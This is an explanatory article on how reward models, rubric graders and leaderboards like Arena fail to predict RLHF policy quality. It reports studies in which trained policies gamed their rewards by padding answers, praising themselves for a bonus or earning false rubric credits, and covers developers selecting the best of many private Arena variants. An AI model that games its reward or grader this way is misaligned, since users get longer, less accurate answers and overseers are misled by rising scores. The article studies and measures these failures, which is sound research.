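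The winning metric, accuracy on human votes, also had an advantage because those votes came from the same website as the votes it predicted. When the researchers adjusted the final ratings for style, such as length and formatting, this metric predicted them slightly less well, while the checkable questions predicted them as well as before.

DPO makes this a less demanding test than PPO would. Each reward model labeled a fixed set of answers from the starting model and was not used again, so the policy could not search for answers that the reward model overrated. Frick and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for other training methods. The two benchmark studies cover PPO with test scores and DPO with human votes, but not PPO with human votes.

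### Similar scores, different policies

As early as 2024, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and reward models with similar accuracy that led to different policies. A more drastic example comes from Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, who compared two LLM judges as sources of reward. Both write an explanation before their verdict. One was Qwen3-14B, a general model, and the other was RRM-32B, a specialized judge. Their accuracies on three benchmarks were nearly identical:

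| Benchmark | Accuracy of Qwen3-14B | Accuracy of RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| RewardBench 2 (as pairs) | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Arena votes | 65.2% | 65.1% |

The researchers trained one Qwen3-8B policy with Qwen3-14B as the judge and another with RRM-32B, using the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on tests of science, code, instruction following and general ability kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge but collapsed with RRM-32B.

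Lai and colleagues think the reason lies in the judges' explanations. In one illustration, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and a judge compares a kind, practical reply with a cold, clinical one. The judge gets full marks on a benchmark whether it picks the kind reply for its kindness or for its bullet points. During training, however, if the judge favors bullet points, a policy can earn reward by adding them. Gemini 3 Pro compared the judges' explanations with reference explanations. When RRM-32B gave the correct verdict, its explanation failed to match the reference in 37% to 62% of cases, depending on the benchmark. For Qwen3-14B, the range was 20% to 40%.

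The paper proposes counting a verdict as correct only if the explanation is also sound. This stricter accuracy had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 with the trained policies' test scores, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. Those figures come from a handful of reward models, and the single failed run strongly affects them. Among the six other reward models with published results, the correlations are 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter version. Ordinary accuracy was a reasonable guide to those six but did not predict the failed run, which is the result a developer would most want to foresee. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations, so the stricter measure partly reflects how much a judge reasons like Gemini.

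*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report from NVIDIA, gives a milder case. The team trained reward models of four sizes on the same 82,000 comparisons, then used each to train the same 7B policy. The 7B reward model scored 92.0% on the original RewardBench, and the 72B one scored 95.2%. With the 7B reward model, the policy raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers, and its style-adjusted score on Arena-Hard, a chat test with an LLM judge, was substantially worse. With the 72B reward model, answer lengths stayed much more stable, the style-adjusted score was the highest of all, and accuracy on the 2025 AIME math competition was about 3 points higher than with the 7B one.

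The benchmark ranked these two reward models correctly, but the 3-point gap was little indication that training with one of them would lead the policy to pad its answers. The gap looks larger when measured in errors, because the 72B model made about 40% fewer. Much like Malik's team, Wang and colleagues found that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually led to poor policies, but the one with the highest score didn't necessarily lead to the best policy.

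### Why accuracy can mislead

Benchmark answers differ from those a policy writes during training. RewardBench 2 draws on 20 models and includes deliberately planted errors, which reward models detected more easily than natural ones in a comparison of versions of its factuality domain. Bai and colleagues' reward model was also less accurate on answers from policies already trained with RLHF. Prompts can also differ from those in the reward model's training data. In the NVIDIA project, such prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, so the team trained the policy only on prompts from that data. Best-of-16 sampling is much less exposed to this problem because it only selects among answers that the starting model already writes.

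Another reason is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on their size. In a simplified setting, a training step changes an answer's log-probability, relative to the other answers, in proportion to

push = its probability × (its score − the policy's average score)

A more accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when a reward model gives a policy's answers nearly equal scores, both the proxy reward and the true reward rise slowly. Accuracy doesn't measure the gaps between scores, so dividing every score by 100 leaves it unchanged but makes the reward's effect on each policy update 100 times weaker.

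Some training methods correct for the scale of the scores. The version of GRPO in the NVIDIA project divides each group's score differences by their standard deviation, which cancels out a uniform shrinkage but can't create differences where there are none. Suppose one kind of answer scores 1 and all others score 0. If the policy writes the better kind 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight answers contain only zeros and provide no training signal. If another policy writes it half the time, 99% of groups contain both kinds. The second policy would learn much faster from the same reward model. The best reward model therefore depends on the policy, and a benchmark score that ignores the policy can't reflect this.

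Accuracy also counts every ranking error equally, although some do no damage. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which errors matter by analyzing how training changes the probability of each answer. If two bad answers both score below the policy's average, training generally makes both less likely, so ranking them in the wrong order hardly matters. Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes also have little effect, because the training effect on an answer is proportional to its probability.

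Some reward model errors help the policy learn the best answer. Suppose the best answer deserves a score of 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and all others −1. The policy writes the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time, so its average score is −0.62. Training pushes the policy toward each answer by the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the average. That push is 0.20 × 1.42, or 0.284, for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 1.62, or 0.016, for the best one. The policy soon writes the mediocre answer almost every time and rarely tries the best one. If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, the push toward it would be slightly negative, and the best answer would gain ground from the start. Shang and colleagues proved that the delay caused by a mediocre answer can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough.

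They saw a similar effect in a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained on prompts that each set two rules. An answer that followed only one rule earned half the reward. When one rule was much easier at the start, the policy sometimes learned only that rule. In those cases, rewarding only answers that followed both rules could teach the policy both.

### Two reward models with the same accuracy

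A small example shows how far accuracy and training can diverge. A policy writes eight answers equally often, with true qualities from 1 to 8. Reward models X and Y score them as follows:

| True quality | Score from X | Score from Y |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |

Each reward model gets 7 of the 28 pairs wrong, so both are 75% accurate. X puts the four worst answers in reverse order and swaps two of the better ones. Y gives the worst answer, perhaps a fluent fabrication, the highest score but ranks the rest correctly.

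We then optimize the policy against each reward model with a KL penalty of β = 1. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^score and rescales the results to sum to 1. With both reward models, the average proxy score rises from 4.5 to 7.4 and the KL divergence is about 1 nat. But true quality rises from 4.5 to 7.3 with X and falls from 4.5 to 3.4 with Y. A team that looked only at accuracy, the reward curve and KL would see no difference between the two runs.

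The one-in-four format of RewardBench 2 would do better here. If the benchmark drew random sets of four from these answers, X would pick the best one 90% of the time and Y only 50%, because Y fails whenever the set includes the fabrication. But if the benchmark left out the fabrication, it would favor Y, the reward model that ruins the policy, because Y ranks every remaining pair correctly and X only 81% of them.

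### Making benchmarks more predictive

Shang and colleagues turned their analysis into a metric called harm-aware accuracy. It counts a ranking error only if the worse answer's score is at least as high as both the better answer's score and the policy's average score. In the example above, X's harm-aware accuracy is 96%, while Y's stays at 75%. Estimating the average requires some answers from the policy, which takes little compute compared with a training run.

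They tested harm-aware accuracy by training four language models, with 1B to 3B parameters, against 13 reward models, with three runs for each combination. It usually predicted the gains from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to write didn't consistently improve the predictions.

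That experiment used another reward model, ArmoRM, to measure true quality, and none of the policies trained against it. The trends were similar when a GPT model judged the policies instead, but there were no human ratings. If ArmoRM shares errors with some of the 13 reward models, the correlations with human judgement could be lower or higher than the ones measured.

Other researchers have tried to improve the test items. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for benchmark designs that predict how badly a reward model will be overoptimized. They make three recommendations:

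- Right and wrong answers should differ as little as possible apart from correctness, so that a reward model can't succeed by recognizing style.
- Each reward model should face many comparisons across a wide range of right and wrong answers.
- The answers should come from a variety of models.

RewardBench 2 follows much of this advice. It uses three wrong answers per prompt and a varied pool of models. In the instruction-following domain, all four answers to a prompt come from the same model, so that their general quality is similar. Yet in its PPO experiments, the highest benchmark scores went to reward models that barely improved the policy.

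*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) further reduces irrelevant differences by pairing two accurate and helpful answers, only one of which meets the needs of the user who asked. The best model tested reached about 76% accuracy. These pairs measure something general benchmarks leave out, since an answer that suits most people can be wrong for the person asking.

Kim and colleagues warn against treating the prediction of overoptimization as the goal. The benchmark designs that tracked overoptimization most closely were less good at predicting some other aspects of the trained policy's performance. Resistance to overoptimization is only one property of a good reward model. For example, a policy could not exploit a reward model that gave every answer the same score, but it could not learn anything from that model either.

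## Rubric graders checked against stronger judges

A benchmark tests a reward model once, before training starts, but researchers can also keep testing it during training by having stronger models regrade the policy's answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues did this at the data company Scale AI. Their training scores came from rubrics, the prompt-specific lists of criteria that developers use for open-ended tasks such as medical advice. They found two ways a rubric score can rise without better answers. The grader can credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the answer can meet the criteria but be worse in ways the rubric leaves out.

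### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric breaks quality into small yes-or-no questions. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reprints one for a question about the typical age of children with nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. Its 16 criteria include giving ages 2 to 3 as the peak, keeping the answer focused on the age range, and numbering at least three anatomical factors. Another criterion requires using each of two medical names for the injury at least twice, which an answer can do just by repeating itself.

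During training, an LLM judge reads each answer and marks every criterion as met or not met. Each criterion has a weight, and

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

An answer that earns 12 of 20 available points gets a reward of 0.6, and GRPO uses that number like any other reward.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, all with automatically generated rubrics. They trained twice in each domain, once with a weak grader that is cheap to run (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and changed nothing else. Every 25 training steps, a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policy's answers to 300 held-out prompts per domain. The panel used the same rubrics and grading instructions as the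 training grader but never supplied reward. Any gap between the panel's scores and the training grader's comes from the graders, since everything else is identical.

### Credits that the whole panel rejects

The exploitation rate measures how much of what the policy has just learned to get credit for is false, by the panel's standard. It looks only at criteria that the training grader credits at one checkpoint and did not credit at the checkpoint before:

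exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the training grader starts crediting four criteria, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. All three panel judges accept the criterion with weight 4 and reject those with weights 3 and 1. Two of the three reject the one with weight 2. The exploitation rate counts only credits that all three judges reject, so it is (3 + 1)/10, or 40%. A majority vote would also count the criterion with weight 2, raising the rate to 60%.

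| Domain | Training grader | Agreement with panel majority before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising until almost the end of each run, while the panel's score improved much less and stalled long before that. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 and ended at about 0.36. So the policy did learn to satisfy more of the rubric, even with the weak grader. With the strong grader, the two scores stayed close together.

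These percentages cover only newly credited criteria, so they don't show what share of the total gain is false. The rate can be high even when a policy has stopped changing. If such a policy meets 30 of 100 equally weighted criteria and the grader gets each verdict wrong at random 10% of the time, then at every checkpoint the grader newly credits about 6.3 criteria that the answers don't meet and 2.7 that they do. That gives an exploitation rate of 70%, although the policy has learned nothing. Some of the rise in this rate under the weak grader may therefore reflect a slowdown in genuine gains. But random errors alone would leave the training reward flat, and it kept climbing, so the policy must also have been gaining false credits.

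In about 36% of 53,447 false credits, the criterion had several parts and the grader accepted an answer that covered only some of them, such as one that listed two symptoms instead of the required three. In another 35%, the grader credited something that the answer only implied or left out, such as the required reason for a recommendation. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues interpret this similarity as a sign that rubric grading has some general weaknesses. It may also come partly from the method, because GPT-5.4 described the cause of every error and another GPT model sorted the descriptions.

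The pattern was similar across policy sizes. With the weak grader in medicine, the exploitation rates of the 14B and 32B policies also started at about 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The larger policies earned higher panel scores, but false credits made up a similar share of their new credits.

As an outside check, the researchers ran the medical policies on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1, which was neither a training grader nor a panel member, graded the responses. With the weak training grader, the HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong grader, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450. The paper reports that the weak run lost 25% of its gain, but the listed scores give a loss of 19%. Even 19% may be slightly high, because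 the peak is the best of ten noisy readings. The final gap of almost 4 points between the two policies is firmer evidence, although each policy comes from a single training run.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

The exploitation rate requires three frontier models to grade every answer, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt and had it write ten answers to each question. Then they measured how probable the same policy finds those answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

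self-internalization gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative because the policy could see the rubric when it wrote the answers. At a gap of −0.4, each token is on geometric average e^−0.4, or 67%, as probable without the rubric as with it. At −0.2, it is 82% as probable. As the gap approaches zero, the policy increasingly writes as if it could see the rubric.

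With the strong grader, the gap closed steadily. With the weak grader, it plateaued or reversed partway through training, as the panel's score did. The correlation between the gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97 within each run. Two curves that both rise and flatten often correlate highly, so the timing of the peaks is more informative. In all four runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. The training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint every time, so it did not indicate that training should stop earlier.

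In the medical runs with the weak grader, across all three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13 points of panel score out of 100. Stopping at the peak of the training reward would have lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. Stopping early therefore saves compute but recovers little quality, and using a better grader mattered more.

The gap could also close because the answers written with the rubric got worse. The panel graded those answers in both weak-grader runs and found no such decline. In medicine, it gave the untrained model 0.75 when the rubric was in the prompt. Without the rubric, the same model never scored above about 0.38, even after training.

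### When the rubric leaves things out

A perfectly accurate grader would remove the false credits, but it would still score only what the rubric lists. Suppose a short, correct answer meets 6 of 10 equally weighted criteria, while a long answer meets 8 but also contains three false statements that no criterion covers. The grader gives the short answer 0.6 and the long one 0.8, so training moves the policy towards the long answer.

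To see whether this happened in practice, the researchers had the three panel models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong grader with answers from the model it started from. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. Both methods gave a clear winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the panel chose the trained policy when using the rubric and the starting model when not using it.

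The judges without the rubric also rated particular qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. It contained more factual claims, and more incorrect ones.

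The make-up of the rubrics is a likely explanation. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%, since nobody can list every way an answer could go wrong as easily as what it should mention. Over training, answers went from satisfying 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, and from 51.6% of the second kind to 49.6%. After weighting, the first change added 13.4 points to the score and the second subtracted 0.2. Even if the policy had failed every criterion of the second kind, it would have lost only 4.4 points and still scored well above where it started.

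This evidence is correlational, and the researchers did not train on rebalanced rubrics to test the explanation. They suggest adding criteria about what to avoid, changing the weights, or updating the rubric as the policy changes. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in rubrics before training.

The size of the preference for the starting model also depends on the judges' instructions. The judges had no rubric for each prompt, but the researchers told them to penalize padding, count false claims, and rate a short accurate answer above a longer list with several mistakes, which favors the starting model's style. But LLM judges often favor longer answers, and that bias doesn't easily explain a clear preference for shorter ones. The researchers report no human ratings of these answers.

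In a related comparison across all four runs, training with the strong grader instead of the weak one reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even in science, the policy trained with the strong grader won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting model when the judges had no rubric.

The other checks did not reveal this problem. The panel's rubric score and the self-internalization gap both track how well answers satisfy the rubric, and the gap kept closing until the end of the runs with the strong grader. HealthBench has the same weakness because it also grades answers against rubrics. The policy's HealthBench score rose by about 10 points, but judges without the rubric preferred the starting model on 57% of the prompts where both methods gave a clear winner. This reversal is much smaller than the one on the training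 rubrics, perhaps because HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to avoiding errors and unwanted content.

### Can a fixed bias bend the curves?

All these comparisons rely on LLM judges, which have biases of their own. In their August 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias can't explain why one judge's scores fall while another's rise, because it would shift all of a judge's scores by the same amount. They trained Qwen3 models on rubric rewards from GPT-4o-mini and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge, regrade the answers every 20 steps on separate benchmarks. For the 8B policy in medicine, the two scores rose together at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the gold score fell by 22 points from its peak.

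The argument is correct if the bias adds the same amount to every answer. A judge that is always 10 points too generous gives a curve 10 points too high with exactly the right shape. But a judge can also apply a fixed rule to a feature that only some answers have:

average score = true quality + bias × share of answers with the feature

If training changes that share, the curve bends although the judge never changes. Suppose quality stays at 60 throughout while the policy learns to open its answers with a bulleted summary. The training judge gives such answers 20 points too many, and the gold judge gives them 10 too few:

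| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a summary | 10% | 90% |
| True quality | 60 | 60 |
| Training judge's score | 62 | 78 |
| Gold judge's score | 59 | 51 |

These curves look just like those of a policy that is getting worse while it exploits its grader. A fixed bias can also hide a real decline. If the gold judge instead scored summaries 10 points too high, and quality fell from 60 to 52, its score would be 61 at both points.

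Differences between real graders are not constant either. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared its own HealthBench scores for one open model with those OpenAI published. Its grader gave higher scores on the full benchmark and the hard subset but scores 6.4 points lower on the consensus subset, so no single correction could make the two sets of scores match. A policy that shifts from one type of criterion to another could therefore change the gap between two graders without any change in quality.

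Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately created such a bias in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B on a clean rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 for one chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. The bonus rule stayed the same throughout training. In six of eight settings, the combined reward kept rising after the policy learned to earn the bonus, while the clean score levelled off or fell. In the other two, the policy never exploited the bonus, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature by chance.

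This shows that a fixed preference for a style is enough to make two curves diverge. In this experiment the bias was in the training reward, so the divergence did reveal exploitation. The clean score came from the same model as the judge that awarded the bonus, but some independent evidence comes from IFBench, a test of verifiable instructions. After the policy learned to praise itself on instruction-following tasks, its IFBench score fell from 31.7 to 23.7. Training without the bonus instead raised the score to 33.3.

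Arena-Hard, which also uses an LLM judge, did not reveal this damage. The self-praising policy scored 10.5 on it, slightly above the starting model's 10.3 and well above the 8.5 of the policy trained without the bonus. The policy began to exploit one bonus at around step 68, but self-praise took until about step 460 on medical prompts and 478 on instruction-following. A check for divergence at step 400 would have found nothing wrong in those two runs.

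Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out a gold judge whose errors change with the policy, so they also looked at the answers. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in science every one hit the length limit. A real decline is therefore the likelier explanation, though the shape of the curves alone would not show that.

Their proposed remedy is to leave out a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy can't rely on any one of them. All answers to a prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. For the 8B policy, leaving out half the criteria raised the average gold score late in training by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science, but the peak score in medicine barely changed. The medical result could be due to chance, because when the researchers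 repeated one medical setting with a 4B policy, the two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, a bigger difference than most of the medical gains they report. Leaving out criteria also can't make up for anything missing from the rubric.

### What agreement with experts supports

Mahmoud and colleagues tested their judges against medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria per domain as passed or failed. They measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "pass" and "fail". The F1 for "pass" is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's passes that the experts also passed and the share of the experts' passes that the judge also passed. Averaging the two scores stops a judge from scoring well by always choosing the more common verdict. If 70% of the labels were fails, a judge that failed everything would be right 70% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only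 41 out of 100.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training grader) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training grader) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel's members agree with experts about as well as experts tend to agree with one another, scoring 79.4 to 81.3. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports macro-F1 between physicians of 0.57 to 0.73 on HealthBench, depending on the theme. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of items. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it supports using the panel to grade ordinary answers criterion by criterion. The results also confirm that GPT-4o-mini is the worse grader, by about 4 to 6 points.

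The strong training grader matched the experts as well as the panel did, so these figures are no reason to trust the panel over it. When two equally accurate graders disagree on a yes-or-no question, each is right about half the time. Many of the 15 to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected under GPT-OSS-120B could therefore be the panel's mistakes. The claim that a better grader still leaves some false credits is plausible, but these figures can't establish how many.

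Unanimity among the judges adds less certainty than it seems to. Each panel member gave the same verdict as the majority of the other two on 95 to 97% of criteria, yet none scored much above 80 against the experts. These figures cover different answers and use different measures, but they suggest that when the judges disagree with the experts, they mostly do so together. The experts will be wrong in some of those cases. Still, if the judges' mistakes were largely independent, the unanimous verdict should have matched the experts better than a single judge did, and it didn't.

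Other studies have found the same dependence between judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide how pairs of sentences relate, with the majority view of 100 people as the answer key. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.34 between judges from different families on product data. At such correlations, a panel of three is equivalent to about 1.7 or 1.8 independent judges. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as a lower bound because they count a credit as exploitation only if every judge rejects it. The rates are a lower bound only if unanimous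 rejections are nearly always correct.

The panel does avoid self-preference bias, the tendency of models to prefer their own answers. The policies in the Scale AI study are Qwen models and the panel's members come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so none of them graded its own family's answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that judges can be more than 50% more likely to pass an answer on a criterion it failed when the answer is their own, even if a program could check the criterion. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to clinical questions, and each placed its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.2 places on average.

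The most serious limit is that the experts graded answers written by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which no training had optimized against a rubric. In the medical run with the weak grader, answers grew to about four times their original length. A panel judge might overlook a required fact in so much text and reject a criterion that the answer meets. Such mistakes would become more common as answers got longer, raising the exploitation rate. The expert labels also cover single criteria, so they can't validate the judges' overall preference for the starting model. Settling either question would take expert ratings of answers from early and late in the same training run, which neither Mahmoud and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues collected.

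## Public leaderboards and automatic win rates

Public leaderboards collect more human ratings than any single study can. The best known is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. In June 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

The site became the usual outside check on RLHF gains because its voters are not the labelers whose judgments trained the reward model, and new prompts arrive every day. If a policy has only learned the quirks of its reward model, voters asking their own questions have no obvious reason to prefer it.

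### From blind votes to a rating

Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that reward models learn from, to all the votes at once. Each model gets a strength β in place of an answer's reward score, and a conversion puts it on the Elo scale:

Arena score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β

The fit can rank models that were never compared directly. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C equally often, each lead is 70 points, so A should beat C 69% of the time. A model's score has a standard error of about 347/√n after n votes against equally strong opponents, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000.

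Prompts on the site often repeat. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the site, found that about 20% of the prompts sent to Cohere's models were duplicates within the same month, and that 7.3% of those from December 2024 came back word for word in January. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. The site's visitors also lean towards software developers, and one sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about Star Trek but none about Chaucer.

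The mix of prompts also shifts. Russian prompts went from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. By spring 2025, 205 of the 243 public models were getting almost no new votes, so their scores reflected an older mix. A developer who compares this year's model with one that Arena retired two years ago is comparing scores from different mixes of prompts.

### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417. Its announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and published more than 2,000 of its comparisons. Simon Willison (2025) quotes both statements. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental model's answers were consistently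 longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. AINews reported that when LMArena rated the public version, it ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The votes may well have measured the experimental model correctly, but the result was wrongly credited to a different model. The episode also suggests that tuning for chat can change an Arena rating substantially, although Meta didn't publish how the two versions differed.

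### Publishing the best of several variants

Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested many more versions before that release. Between January and March 2025 they collected 5,864 comparisons from the site, asking each anonymous model who had trained it. They attributed 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta and 10 to Google. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misstate who made them. Developers saw the scores of their private variants and could choose to publish only the best.

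As with checkpoints, choosing the best score inflates it even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer submits ten identical copies of a model, and each score has a standard error of 15 points, which corresponds to about 540 votes. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best copy will score about 23 points too high on average. The inflation is about 8 points with two copies and 30 with 27. A 23-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only 53%, but it can matter when models are close. For example, Arena's ratings of nine policies, each trained with a different reward model, spanned just 44 points.

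Singh and colleagues simulated much larger gains. Their summary gives about 100 points from ten variants, while their detailed account gives about 50 from 20. Luck alone could produce 100 points from ten variants only if each score had a standard error of 65, or about 29 votes. Otherwise the variants must really differ, and then much of the gain is real. The true scores and the errors add up like quality and noise in regressional Goodhart, so the same formula divides the gain between them:

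| Spread of true scores (standard deviation) | Standard error of each score | Lead of the best of ten over the average variant | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| 36 | 15 | 60 | 51 | 9 |
| 63 | 15 | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| 0 | 65 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

At a given level of noise, the larger the gain, the smaller the share of it that is due to luck. But a real gain here means only that Arena's voters prefer the variant, and the selection can still favor whichever variant best suits their taste for long or cheerful answers. A developer who tests ten variants also has ten chances at a high score, which is an advantage over a developer who submits one model.

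Singh and colleagues also tried this on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Given the margins of error, identical models would score at least 17 points apart more than a quarter of the time. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap is probably not all chance, but the true difference could be anywhere from about 5 to 70 points.

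### LMArena's reply and the rules since then

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the simulated gains depended on the researchers' arbitrary choice of score spread. It put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The calculation for identical variants gives about 14 points, so the two sides nearly agree on how much luck adds to the score. They disagree about how much variants really differ and whether finding the best one counts as a distortion. LMArena said it was good that the site helps developers find their best model.

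The organizers also pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. This is true but doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes the higher of two scores benefits from this kind of error. The dispute over the figure for open models was mostly about definitions. LMArena objected to 8.8% and gave 40.9% instead, but the lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding models with downloadable weights brings the researchers' own total to about 39%.

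LMArena said that any developer could test private variants and that its rules for doing so had been public since March 2024. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a "preliminary" tag appeared in September 2025. If the site pools new votes with the old ones, they correct the inflation only gradually. With 2,000 votes before release and 2,000 after, half of the inflation due to luck would remain. Counting only the new votes would remove it.

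Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers privately test several variants and see their results, and withdraw models. But a developer that wants a score listed at an early release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the score if the two differ. That rule addresses the Llama 4 problem. Publishing every variant's score, as Singh and colleagues recommended, would have addressed the selection effect more directly.

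### Training on the test's own prompts

Developers also receive data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. The shares were uneven partly because the site showed some companies' models far more often than others. On their busiest days in the sample, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in about 34% of comparisons, while the highest daily figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%.

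To see what such data is worth, the researchers fine-tuned a 7B model on three mixtures of examples. They tested the results on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site on which an LLM judge picks the winner, and on the multiple-choice test MMLU:

| Share of Arena data in training | Arena-Hard win rate against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
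| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

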